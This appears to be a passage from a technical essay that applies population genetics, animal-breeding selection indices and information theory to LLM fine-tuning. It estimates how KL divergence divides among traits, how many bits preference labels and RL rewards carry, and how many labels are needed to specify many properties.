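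N / [u(1 + 4Nu)] bits.

For a population of 100 and a mutation rate of one in 10,000, those figures are about 6,900 and 960,000. When selection is weak, doubling its strength quadruples both the information and the cost, so the ratio of information to cost stays the same. As the information approaches its maximum of 1 bit, the cost keeps rising, so the ratio falls.

A weakly selected gene holds very little information, so the method needs many of them. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, with each gene giving the same 1% advantage. The population settled at 88 bits, or 0.088 per gene, which means each good variant was present about 67% of the time. Maintaining this took only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. In a larger simulation with 10,000 genes, strong selection did worse than it would have with independent genes, because a good variant can disappear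 along with the bad ones that accompany it. Without recombination, the population maintained less information for the same amount of selection.

Selection in the first simulation acted on a single trait, the number of good variants. That trait took up all 88 bits because random genomes almost never score so high. The number of traits selection can optimize therefore depends on how rare each trait is by default. If the traits are statistically independent without selection, the bits they require add up, so 88 bits could fix at most 88 yes-or-no traits that come out right half the time by chance, or 8 that come out right one time in 1,000.

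### From evolution to fine-tuning

The comparison uses two methods of selecting responses. Best-of-m sampling keeps the best of m responses and leaves the model unchanged. Policy gradient algorithms, the usual choice for the reinforcement learning stage, calculate how to adjust the model's weights to make each sampled response more or less likely, depending on its reward. They then average those adjustments into one update.

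| Evolution | Fine-tuning | Best-of-m sampling | Policy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants | Sampled responses | Holds | Holds |
| Fitness | Reward | Holds for one round | Holds for movement, fails for information |
| Recombination | Averaging of gradients | Absent | Holds in part |
| Mutation | Later training | Absent | Mostly fails |

The match between fitness and reward can be exact. If a prompt's possible responses are the population and exp(reward/β) is their fitness, one round of selection turns the base model's probabilities into the exact solution of the KL-penalized training objective. The cost C is then the KL divergence from the base model, and this divergence is the selection pressure. A real network only approximates that solution.

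Best-of-m sampling resembles a single generation of truncation selection, but it is slightly weaker than Yudkowsky's arithmetic suggests. Keeping only the top eighth of all responses takes 3 bits, but choosing the best of eight draws moves the output distribution by at most 1.74 bits, because about a third of the time none of the eight is in the top eighth. The selection also doesn't accumulate, since the next prompt starts from the same model. If 20 properties are independent and each appears in half of the base model's responses, a response with all 20 turns up about once in a million draws.

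Policy gradients can train a model toward responses with all 20 properties without first sampling one. One response may earn its reward for brevity and another for accuracy, and the averaged update makes both properties more likely. Recombination gives the same advantage in MacKay's model, and both require that partial progress be rewarded. If only a response with all 20 properties earns a reward, the algorithm again has no differences in reward to learn from.

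The comparison with recombination does not hold inside the network, because recombination moves separate pieces of DNA, whereas one set of weights produces both warmth and accuracy, so the two can interfere. Gradients also have an advantage over mutation, which changes DNA regardless of the effect. For any response the model has sampled, the algorithm can calculate which way to move every weight to make that response more likely.

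Haldane's limit on deaths does not apply to training a language model, because a developer can discard a million responses without endangering the model. Hledík and colleagues make a similar point about artificial selection, where the natural measure of resources used is the number of evaluations. They add that selecting too hard increases the immediate gain but reduces the eventual gain, because it uses up the variety that later selection needs. The same can happen when a language model's responses become nearly identical, because few differences remain to select between.

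The most important failure is that a reward model's scores provide no new evidence about the developer's wishes, however many responses it scores, whereas in nature each generation's deaths from cold provide new evidence about the actual climate. The bound of Hledík and colleagues, with N as the number of scored responses, can therefore limit how far selection moves a model, but it doesn't measure how much the model has learned about the 20 properties. Watkins's measure, the mutual information between Alice's rule and the fly, is the better guide to that. The two quantities are linked by an inequality. Averaged over the wishes a developer might have, one response can't provide more bits of information about the wish than the KL divergence from the base model.

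The comparison between natural selection and training is weakest for mutation. Mutations occur at random in every generation, so a species needs continual selection to keep the information it already has. A model whose weights nobody changes keeps all its trained properties without further selection. Later training can erode those properties, but it happens only when a developer chooses to do it, and it pushes the weights in a consistent direction. The formulas for how much selection is needed to maintain genetic information therefore don't carry over to models.

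## How selection pressure divides among several traits

Animal breeders, like developers, start with a list of wanted traits and a limited number of candidates. *Genetic change of multiple traits* (Van der Werf, 2005) describes the ideal dairy cow as one that gives plenty of protein-rich milk, stays healthy and fertile, and eats a lot of roughage. A breeder who keeps one calf in ten has to divide that selection among all the traits on the list.

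In 1942, L. N. Hazel and J. L. Lush compared three ways to select for several traits. In tandem selection, the breeder improves one trait at a time over successive generations. With independent culling levels, the breeder sets a cutoff for each trait and discards any animal that misses one. In index selection, the breeder adds up each animal's weighted trait scores and keeps the animals with the highest totals. *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection* (Young, 1961) reports their conclusion that index selection gains the most and tandem selection the least. Hazel and Lush assumed independent traits with the same value, spread and heritability (the share of the variation between animals that comes from inherited differences).

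To see how the index divides its effect, measure each trait in standard deviations from the herd's average. Let g be the number of standard deviations by which the chosen animals exceed the average on whatever score the breeder uses. For a normally distributed score, keeping the best tenth gives a g of about 1.75. With k independent traits and equal weights, the index is

I = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k.

The variances of independent traits add up, so I has a variance of k and a standard deviation of √k. The chosen animals therefore exceed the average total by g√k. All k traits contribute equally to that lead, so each rises by

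g√k / k = g/√k.

When a breeder selects for k traits at once, each trait gets 1/√k of the gain it would get if the breeder selected for it alone. The offspring inherit only a fraction of the gain, but that fraction is the same for every trait, so the ratio doesn't change.

If a breeder keeps one animal in ten, a trait selected alone gains 1.75 standard deviations, and each of eight traits selected with the index gains 0.62. With equal cutoffs, the breeder has to keep the top 75% on each trait (the eighth root of one-tenth), and each trait gains only 0.42. Cutoffs do worse than the index because they discard an animal that is excellent on seven traits but narrowly misses the cutoff on the eighth. Tandem selection raises one trait by 1.75 per generation and leaves the others unchanged, for an average gain of 0.22 per trait.

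As the number of traits k grows, each trait gains less, but the sum of the gains rises. Eight traits that each gain 0.62 standard deviations gain almost 5 in total, compared with 1.75 for a single trait. The total under the index is g√k, where g is the single-trait gain, which is √k times the total under tandem selection.

### Unequal and correlated traits

When traits differ in importance, a selection index with weights w gives trait j a share wⱼ/√(Σw²) of the gain it would make if selected alone, provided the traits are independent and equally heritable. With two traits weighted 3 to 1, the first gets 95% of its solo gain and the second 32%. Adding a minor trait to an index therefore reduces the major trait's gain only slightly. Young calculated that the index beats tandem selection by 41% for two equally important traits, 12% if one matters twice as much as the other, and 5% if it matters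 three times as much. He suggests that at 3 to 1 a breeder might as well select for the important trait alone.

Correlation can change the division far more. If every pair of traits has the same correlation ρ, both in the animals' measurements and in their genes, the index has a variance of k(1 + (k − 1)ρ), and each trait gets

√[(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k]

of its solo gain. Positive correlation makes the division milder, because an animal that is good on one trait is usually good on the others. However many traits the breeder adds, the share never drops below √ρ. Negative correlation makes the division harsher, and with a long list even a slight one does a lot of damage. Sixteen traits with a correlation of −0.05 between every pair each get 12.5% of their solo gain, half of what independent traits would get. At −1/15, the lowest value possible for sixteen traits, an equally weighted index has no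 variation left and nothing improves.

Conflicting traits are harder to improve together, even though the index has a larger advantage over tandem selection for them. In Young's figures for two equally important traits, the index beats tandem selection by about 15% when the correlation is 0.5 and by 100% when it is −0.5. By the formula above, each trait's share under the index falls from 87% to 50% between those two cases. Tandem selection loses even more, because every gain on one trait sets the other back when the correlation is negative.

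Such conflicts are common on farms. Van der Werf lists pigs that grow faster but have smaller litters, and sheep that grow more wool but coarser fibers. He adds that unfavorable correlations make the best plan much more sensitive to the weights given to the traits. Selecting on an index can even worsen a trait the breeder wants to improve. In Young's example, selecting sheep on an index of fleece weight and the number of crimps, or waves, in the wool would be expected to reduce the crimps over later generations, because the index maximizes total value and the extra wool is worth more than the lost crimps.

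### The same division in a language model

For a language model, the KL divergence from the base model takes the place of the fraction of animals kept in breeding. Suppose a developer scores every response on k traits, such as brevity and warmth, and the base model's scores are independent and normally distributed, each scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If training moves the average score on each trait i to dᵢ, the least divergence that can produce these shifts is (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²)/2 nats.

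Let Q be the base model's distribution of scores and P the trained model's. Let Q* be a copy of Q in which each bell curve has slid over by dᵢ without changing shape. The divergence splits into two parts:

D(P ‖ Q) = D(P ‖ Q*) + the average under P of ln(Q*/Q).

For normal curves, ln(Q*/Q) equals Σ(dᵢxᵢ − dᵢ²/2). The average of xᵢ under P is dᵢ, so the second part comes to Σdᵢ² − Σdᵢ²/2, or Σdᵢ²/2. The first part can't be negative, and therefore

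D(P ‖ Q) ≥ Σdᵢ²/2 nats.

Whole responses diverge at least as much as their scores do, for the same reason that a genotype diverges at least as much as the traits it produces. With a budget of B nats, then, the squares of the shifts can add up to at most 2B. If the developer divides the budget equally, each trait moves by at most

√(2B/k).

This is the same 1/√k factor as in breeding. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a more general version for a single reward, showing that the average reward can rise by at most √(2σ² × KL). The bound holds whenever extreme rewards are no more common under the base model than under a normal curve with variance σ². A better algorithm can't exceed this limit, but a base model that produced very high scores more often could.

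Beirami and colleagues proved a formula that puts the divergence of best-of-100 sampling from the base model at no more than about 3.6 nats. The actual divergence is very close to that when the base model rarely repeats a response. If the score measures one normally distributed trait, the best of 100 responses averages 2.5 standard deviations above the base model's mean, a little under the limit of 2.7 that 3.6 nats would allow. The typical selected response then beats 99% of the base model's responses on that trait. If the score is instead the sum of 16 independent traits, each trait gains 2.5/√16, or about 0.63 standard deviations, and the typical selected response beats about 73% of the base model's on any one of them. The gains across all 16 traits add up to 10 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 when selecting on one trait.

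| Correlation between each pair of 16 traits | Share of solo gain | Gain per trait under best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 12.5% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 25% | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 1.83 |

Raising all 16 independent traits by the full 2.5 standard deviations would take 50 nats of divergence. Best-of-m sampling would need more than 10^22 draws to diverge that much. The difficulty is partly in the method, because sampling has to produce a single response that happens to be good on every trait. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes a sequence of independent parts whose reward is the average of the parts' rewards. An ideal shift toward higher reward requires the same divergence whether it treats the parts separately or together, but choosing the best of several whole sequences becomes inefficient as they get longer. If a response had 16 separate parts, each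 with its own trait, a developer could pick the best of 100 versions of each part and raise every trait by 2.5 standard deviations with 1,600 draws. The paper acknowledges that language models do not produce independent parts, and a developer can't sample a response's warmth separately from its accuracy. Training by gradients doesn't depend on drawing a perfect sample, but it still requires the 50 nats.

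### All-or-nothing demands

The √k rule assumes that a small gain in each trait is useful. Some tasks instead require every property at once, as when a medical answer must name the right drug, the right dose and every serious interaction. If ten independent properties each appear in half of the base model's responses, all ten appear together in one response in 1,024.

If the score counts how many of the ten properties a response has, best-of-100 sampling raises the average from 5 to 8.75, but the chosen response has all ten only 9% of the time. If the score rewards only responses with all ten, the chance of finding one is the same 9%, and on the other 91% of prompts the method picks a response at random and gets about five properties.

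Guaranteeing one of these properties takes 1 bit of divergence, or 0.69 nats, so guaranteeing all ten takes 6.9 nats, and doubling the number of properties doubles the divergence required. With the 3.6 nats of best-of-100, a developer could guarantee five of the ten properties and leave the others at 50%, or use an ideal shift to raise all ten to about 90%. About a third of responses would then have all ten.

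### Matching breeding methods to training methods

Tandem selection resembles sequential fine-tuning, in which a developer trains for accuracy, then for brevity, and then for other traits, but the breeder's penalty for it doesn't fully carry over. Suppose each round of training can move a model by one standard deviation. Four rounds spent on four independent traits in turn raise each trait by 1, while four rounds spent on their sum raise each by 2, because every round adds 1/√4 to all of them. Training on the sum also moves the model further from its base, by 8 nats instead of 2. It is therefore the better method when the number of rounds is limited, but the two methods tie when total divergence is limited, because divergence depends only on where the model ends up. The greater danger of training in sequence is interference, since later rounds can undo earlier gains.

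Cutoffs resemble constrained training, in which the developer sets a minimum for some properties and maximizes another. Finney (1962), in *Genetic gains under three methods of selection*, points out that the comparison favoring the index assumes the breeder wants to maximize one weighted sum. A breeder may instead want to improve one trait while keeping the probability that others fall below set limits small, and cutoffs may then compare better. A developer who wants helpful answers that almost never contain dangerous instructions has this aim. Extra helpfulness shouldn't compensate for a dangerous answer, but a weighted sum would allow it to.

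Constraining a property's average is less strict than setting a cutoff for each response, and the constraint can be met by adjusting the weights in a weighted sum. *Multiple Trait Selection* (Beavis, Lamkey and colleagues) describes a restricted index, which holds one trait constant while improving others. Solving its equations also gives the weight that would have held that trait constant in an ordinary index. Constrained training often works in the same way, by adjusting the weight on a penalty until the average meets the requirement. Breeders can also use a desired-gains index, which calculates the weights from the gains they want. One reason to use it is that breeders rarely know the right weights, which can change over time and from place to place, as Cerón-Rojas and Crossa (2022) note in *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*.

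Index selection corresponds to a weighted-sum reward, the simplest way to train for several properties at once. The developer scores each property separately, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. How the pressure divides depends on each score's variability as well as its weight, because a score that varies more from response to response has more influence on which responses win. Two independent properties with equal weights but standard deviations of 3 and 1 get the same 95% and 32% as a pair weighted 3 to 1. Young's measure of a trait's importance accordingly multiplies its economic value by its heritability and its standard deviation. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on training a model to turn written music into programs, describes the same problem in a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which adds the rewards before rescaling the total, so the components with high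 variance can dominate it.

*GDPO* (2026) proposes rescaling each reward separately, within the group of responses to one prompt, before adding them. Suppose four of eight responses have the right format but the wrong answer, a fifth has the right answer in the wrong format, and three have neither. With one point for each property, the first five responses all score 1, so training reinforces them equally. After separate rescaling, the correct response gets 1.65 and the well-formatted ones get 0.62, because correctness was rarer. In a tool-use test, the method improved learning of both format and correctness. However, it can magnify noise, since dividing by a small spread inflates any reward that hardly varies.

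The gain on a trait also depends on how accurately the trait is measured. In breeding, the gain equals selection intensity times accuracy times the genetic standard deviation, where accuracy is the correlation between an animal's estimated and true genetic value. Van der Werf gives the example of feed intake, which changes slowly even when it is worth a lot of money because it is so hard to measure. If a reward model's score for tact has a correlation of only 0.3 with real tact, raising the score by one standard deviation raises tact by about 0.3 standard deviations, and selecting too hard on the score may eventually make tact worse.

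When two properties on a developer's list overlap, the others get less selection pressure. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) trained copies of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, rewarding one for accuracy, one for clarity and one for conciseness. The accuracy and clarity models stayed close to each other throughout, as measured by KL divergence, while the conciseness model moved steadily away from both. If accuracy and clarity were perfectly correlated and conciseness were independent of them, a developer who weighted all three equally would unintentionally give accuracy double weight. Accuracy and clarity would each get 89% of the gain they would get if rewarded alone, and conciseness would get 45%, whereas three independent properties would get 58% each.

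Correlations among the base model's responses predict these shares for best-of-m sampling, which only chooses among existing responses. They predict the shares less well for training, which can link behaviors that seem largely unrelated in ordinary text, as steering did in experiments by Ong and colleagues.

### One response or many prompts

Because KL divergence is an average per response, a limit of 3.6 nats doesn't cap the total change in the model's behavior across all prompts. If 16 traits each matter on a different kind of prompt, selection can use the full 3.6 nats on each trait where it matters, and each trait can gain the full 2.5 standard deviations. For example, selection among responses to a request for a sorting program can ignore bedside manner.

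Averaging also permits large changes on rare prompts. Moving the model by 50 nats on one prompt in 10,000 adds only 0.005 nats to the average, and 50 nats is enough to raise all 16 traits by 2.5 at once. A developer who monitors only the average divergence could easily overlook such a change.

A limit of 3.6 nats per prompt allows a total of 3.6 million nats of movement over a million prompts, because one change of weights can alter the responses to all of them. The limit doesn't restrict how many different behaviors that movement includes. The division by √k applies only to traits selected for in the same response. If a developer wants 200 independent traits but each prompt calls for only five, best-of-100 sampling can raise each of the five by 1.1 standard deviations, as long as the score ignores the other 195. Scoring all 200 on every prompt would raise each by only 0.18 standard deviations.

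## How much information a label or a reward carries

The developer's 100,000 labels could carry 100,000 bits only if raters never made mistakes. But two people who read the same pair of responses often disagree, and when they do, at least one has misjudged what the developer wants.

### From agreement to bits

Let X be the response that better fits the developer's wishes and Y the response the rater picks. Suppose the rater errs with probability e, whichever response is better. The label carries

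I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Given X, the only uncertainty left in Y is whether the rater erred, so the last term is h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). H(Y) reaches its maximum of 1 bit when either response was equally likely to be the better one. The capacity of a label, meaning the most it can carry about the intended behavior, is therefore

C = 1 − h(e).

A label from a rater who never errs carries 1 bit of information, and a label from one who flips a coin carries none. A label also carries less when its outcome is easy to predict.

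Nobody can observe e directly, but it can be estimated from how often raters agree. If two raters err independently, each with probability e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e². *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 73% agreement for answers to general instructions. That gives an e of about 0.16, so each rater is right about 84% of the time. Since h(0.16) is about 0.64, each label carries about 0.36 bits, and 100,000 labels carry about 36,000 bits.

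Agreement is no higher in more recent studies. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts with at least a master's degree agreed 71.4% of the time when comparing long research reports. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive.

| Judgment | Agreement | Implied accuracy of one rater | Bits per label |
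|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | 56% | 67% | 0.09 |
| Research reports | 71.4% | 83% | 0.34 |
| General instructions | 73% | 84% | 0.36 |

These figures depend on the assumption that every pair is equally hard. If instead 46% of pairs are so clear that everyone agrees, and the rest are coin flips, agreement is still 73%. The average label then carries 0.46 bits if the developer can tell which pairs are clear, but only 0.16 bits otherwise.

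Real pairs vary in difficulty. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements between raters were cases where one rater called a tie and the other chose a side. When both raters chose a side, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.68. If the choices were evenly split, that means 84% raw agreement and about 0.57 bits per label. Recording ties and the strength of each preference therefore helps a developer identify the more reliable labels.

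Filtering can also make published agreement figures look high. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for 40,476 pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They had first kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.27 for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four judgments each, and finds that raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of its pairs. Filtering may improve a dataset, but the agreement that remains is weak evidence of how often the original raters erred.

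Collecting several labels on each pair makes the result more reliable but yields less information per label. If each rater is right 84% of the time, a majority of three is right 93% of the time and carries 0.64 bits. At three labels per pair, 100,000 labels yield about 21,000 bits, compared with 36,000 from labeling a different pair each time.

Reward models can tolerate a lot of label noise. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets, and the reward models kept 79–95% of their peak accuracy. If the original labels were right 84% of the time, those flips would cut the information in each label from 0.36 bits to about 0.05. Accuracy probably stayed this high because the datasets contained far more labels than the models needed to get most test pairs right. The flips did make the models less confident, moving their predicted probabilities toward 50%.

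### When raters share a mistake

The calculation from agreement overestimates the information in a label if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose that on a random 10% of pairs, every rater is drawn toward the worse response because it sounds more confident. Agreement stays at 73%, but accuracy falls from 84% to 77%, and the information per label falls from 0.36 bits to 0.22. Even with unlimited raters, a pair would yield at most 0.53 bits, because the majority would still be wrong 10% of the time.

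A real bias is worse than this because its errors aren't random. They follow a feature of the response, and the reward model can learn to reward that feature as if the developer had asked for it. Lambert's candidates include length, formatting, flattery and the opening words of a response. Comparing raters with each other can't reveal such errors. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether an AI model can replace human annotators, acknowledges that every test that uses human labels as its reference has this limitation.

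Many developers now use AI models as judges, and these share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure the loss with

effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

where J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three stronger models from different companies were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them worth only 1.4. (The formula describes how much averaging reduces random error. It doesn't convert directly into bits.)

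Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been right over 99.9% of the time. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on a similar measure across three datasets, so they also share errors, but fewer of them. A developer who collects labels from nine AI judges for each pair and counts them as nine independent labels will greatly overestimate how much information they carry.

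### Feedback with a higher ceiling

A developer can ask raters for more than one choice per pair. In any format, the most information an answer can carry, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of the number of different answers a rater could give.

| Feedback | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|
| Choice between two responses | 1 |
| Preference on a six-level scale | 2.6 |
| Ranking of four responses | 4.6 |
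| Critique that names one of 24 faults | 4.6 |
| Five attributes of a response, each rated 0 to 4 | 11.6 |
| Pass or fail for each of 20 steps | 20 |
| Pass or fail for each of 500 tokens | 500 |

A ranking of four responses produces six pairwise labels but only 4.6 bits of information, because some of the labels follow from the others. If A beats B and B beats C, the label for A against C adds no information.

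Finer scales help only if training uses the extra levels, and reward modeling often doesn't use them. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 people 1,020 questions about social attitudes, with answers on an 11-point scale, and then merged points to make coarser scales. They tried to predict a larger group's answers from those of a few people, either by averaging or with a trained model. For yes-or-no answers, the trained model had almost no advantage. It needed 44% fewer people to match averaging with five levels, and 54% fewer with eleven.

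Rankings and binary choices also omit how much better one response is than another. A rater who never errs gives the same label whether the worse response has a slightly clumsy sentence or a fatal dosage error. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that training on such data alone can produce a significantly suboptimal model, even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters' inconsistency helps recover the size of the difference, because raters split more evenly when two responses are closer in quality.

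Separate ratings per attribute come closer to what a developer with 20 properties needs. *HelpSteer2* (2024) contains 21,362 responses, each rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. These ratings can carry at most about 248,000 bits, and noise and any overlap between attributes reduce that amount. Agreement between raters on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.47 at first and rose to 0.71 after the dataset's developers kept only the three most similar ratings.

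A critique can identify the reason for a choice, which a binary label leaves out. But most of the entropy in a 50-word critique comes from its wording, so its length is a poor measure of how much it specifies. Some reasons are also much more common than others. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), 90% of the raters' written justifications mentioned something close to the five rated attributes, while 6% mentioned style and 1% flattery. The paper attributes this to its guidelines, which told raters to focus on substance. But raters could also have been swayed by style without noticing or admitting it.

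Training on critiques can work better than training on scores. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) studies models that receive written feedback during training but must answer without it afterward. Its two methods beat strong baselines on tests of reasoning, mathematics and writing.

Step-level rewards can carry a lot of information only if the steps can fail separately. In a 20-step proof where one mistake ruins everything after it, the labels show only where the first mistake occurred, if there was one. That leaves 21 possible outcomes, so the labels carry at most 4.4 bits instead of 20. Token-level rewards have the same problem, since few people could judge 500 tokens independently.

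### What a total leaves out

Even detailed feedback usually becomes a single number before it reaches the language model. Suppose a developer checks ten properties of each response and adds up the passes. If the ten results are independent and each is equally likely to be a pass or a fail, they carry 10 bits. Their total is a whole number from 0 to 10, usually near 5, so its entropy is about 2.7 bits. A total of 7 could come from any of 120 combinations. Adding up the results discards the other 7.3 bits, which identify the properties the response has.

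Unequal weights can preserve those bits in principle. With weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, each of the 1,024 combinations has a different total. But the training algorithm uses only the size of the total and doesn't work out which properties produced it, and the property with a weight of 512 outweighs the other nine combined. The same problem arises with only two scores. *G3PO* (2026) considers a weighted sum of correctness, scored 0 or 1, and a preference score between 0 and 1. The sum always ranks correct answers above incorrect ones only if correctness gets more than half the weight. The paper's method compares correctness before preference, so a high preference score can't make up for a wrong answer.

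Detailed criteria can still make the total more accurate. Lv and colleagues trained a model to write a list of weighted criteria for each research question. Another model scored each report on every criterion and averaged the scores. These lists distinguished preferred from rejected reports better than generic criteria did, and using them as rewards improved the trained systems.

A developer can also recover some of the lost detail by combining many labels with separate measurements of each response. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tried this on chatbots that use what they remember about a person. It used a model to score pairs of responses on features such as relevance and unwarranted assumptions (12 features in one run), then used 291 clear preferences to learn and test a weight for each feature. The weighted scores predicted people's choices 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for an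 AI judge without this training. People's choices determined the weights, but the information about which features each response had came from the scoring model.

### How much one episode carries

In reinforcement learning with automatic checks, each complete response receives a pass or a fail. If it passes with probability p, the result carries at most h(p) bits, where h is the binary entropy function. This limit is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%.

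When successes are rare, each one is very informative, but the average episode carries little information. At a pass rate of one in 1,000, a pass carries about 10 bits and a fail carries 0.0014 bits, for an average of 0.011 bits per episode. A person who wrote out one successful response would supply about 10 bits at once.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that training on 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 responses to each, supplies 320,000 bits. This assumes 1 bit per response, the maximum for a pass-or-fail reward. If every problem had a pass rate of 10%, the maximum would be about 150,000 bits in total. The lab used the 320,000-bit estimate to explain why training a small set of added weights worked as well as training the whole network.

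This rate looks even lower for longer responses. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model gets less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens when it learns from long chains of reasoning, compared with about 3 bits per token when it learns to predict text. A graded reward could carry more, up to 32 bits for a 32-bit number, but according to the essay a model probably couldn't extract more than a few useful bits from it. These counts also don't reflect what the information is about. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the low figures but points out that the reward, unlike most of the information in text, is about success at the task.

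Researchers disagree about whether comparing responses in a group raises the one-bit ceiling. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. This converts a two-valued reward into one that can take many values. *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning* reports a bound by Yingru Li that grows with the logarithm of the batch size.

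But the algorithm calculates those values from G passes and fails, which together hold at most G bits, so rescaling can't add any. It can even lose some, because a group in which every response passes produces the same zero update as one in which every response fails. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group contains both results:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

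With 16 responses per prompt and a pass rate of 1%, only 15% of groups contain both a pass and a fail. A larger group makes a useful comparison more likely for each prompt, but it doesn't raise the limit on how much information each response's reward can carry.

The rewards for a group of G responses often carry far less than G bits. Suppose a problem has one correct answer and the model gives 32 different answers. Either one of them is correct or none is, so there are 33 possible outcomes, which carry at most about 5 bits. If all 32 responses give the same answer, checking them reveals at most 1 bit. By this count, the 10,000 problems in Thinking Machines Lab's example supply at most about 50,000 bits about the correct answers, rather than 320,000.

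### Why a reward model can't add information about intent

An automatic check can supply new information because it compares each response with a known answer or runs the code. A learned reward model can't, because calculations on data can't increase the information the data contain about something else. This is the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory.

Let W be the developer's wishes, B the pretrained models used to build the language model and the reward model, L the labels, and M the final language model. Training calculates M from B, L and random numbers that have nothing to do with W. Once we know B and L, then, M reveals nothing more about W, so I(W; M | B, L) = 0. We can split the information that B, L and M together carry about W in two ways:

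I(W; B, L) + I(W; M | B, L) = I(W; M) + I(W; B, L | M).

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right can't be negative. Therefore

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; B, L) = I(W; B) + I(W; L | B).

The first term on the right is the information about the developer's wishes from pretraining, and the second is what the labels added. With 100,000 labels at 0.36 bits each, the second term can't exceed 36,000 bits. The bound doesn't depend on how many responses the reward model scores. The same argument applies to the reinforcement learning stage alone, with the reward model in place of L, so that stage can't add information about those wishes beyond what the reward model and the pretrained models contain.

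L has to include everything else the developer contributes. Choosing the prompts for reinforcement learning can reveal what the developer cares about, and so can picking the better of two trained versions. B also has to include the reward model's pretraining. If the developer builds the reward model from a larger network, the language model can learn new things from the reward model's scores, but that knowledge came from the larger network's pretraining.

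In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that, by the same inequality, passing labels through a reward model can only lose information. Yet using that reward model to train a language model often works better than training the language model directly on the labels. They prove that the two methods reach the same result under ideal conditions, including perfect optimization and equally expressive models. They favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model is easier to learn from limited data. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among language models that score well under the reward model, which makes better use of the information in the labels without adding any.

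The developer has to collect more feedback to add information about the wishes. New labels on the trained model's own responses can be especially useful because they cover behavior that the earlier labels may have missed. Lambert notes that Llama 2's developers collected preference data in 14 stages.

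## How many labels it takes to specify many properties

A developer who knows how many bits a label carries can calculate the smallest number of labels that could specify k properties. Independent yes-or-no choices about k properties contain k bits in total if both answers are equally likely for each property. If the developer can accept getting a fraction f of the properties wrong, the labels have to supply slightly fewer than k bits.

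### The counting bound

Let W₁ to W_k be the wishes, and let G₁ to G_k be the wishes that an observer would infer from the trained model's behavior. If Gᵢ is wrong with probability f, at most h(f) bits of uncertainty about Wᵢ remain, where h is the binary entropy function. The model's behavior therefore reveals at least 1 − h(f) bits about each wish. The wishes are independent, so these amounts add up to at least k(1 − h(f)) bits. By the data processing inequality, all of that information must have come from the labels (assuming that the base model reveals nothing about the wishes). With n labels that each carry at most C bits,

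n ≥ k(1 − h(f)) / C.

Specifying a property with 95% accuracy takes 1 − h(0.05), or 0.71 bits. The 73% agreement between raters implies 0.36 bits per label, so 1,000 properties need at least about 2,000 labels.

Many properties take more than one bit to describe. If each takes 1,000 bits and the developer accepts errors in 5% of those bits, the minimum number of labels rises a thousandfold.

| Properties | Bits to describe each | Minimum labels |
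|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 million |

A stricter requirement, that 95% of the 1,000-bit descriptions be exactly right, raises the last figure to about 2.6 million. With 100,000 labels, a developer could specify at most about 50,000 one-bit properties or about 50 properties of 1,000 bits each.

The developer can't get below this minimum by choosing questions cleverly, because each label carries at most C bits even if the developer studies all the earlier labels before picking the next pair of responses. Badly chosen questions can require far more labels than the minimum.

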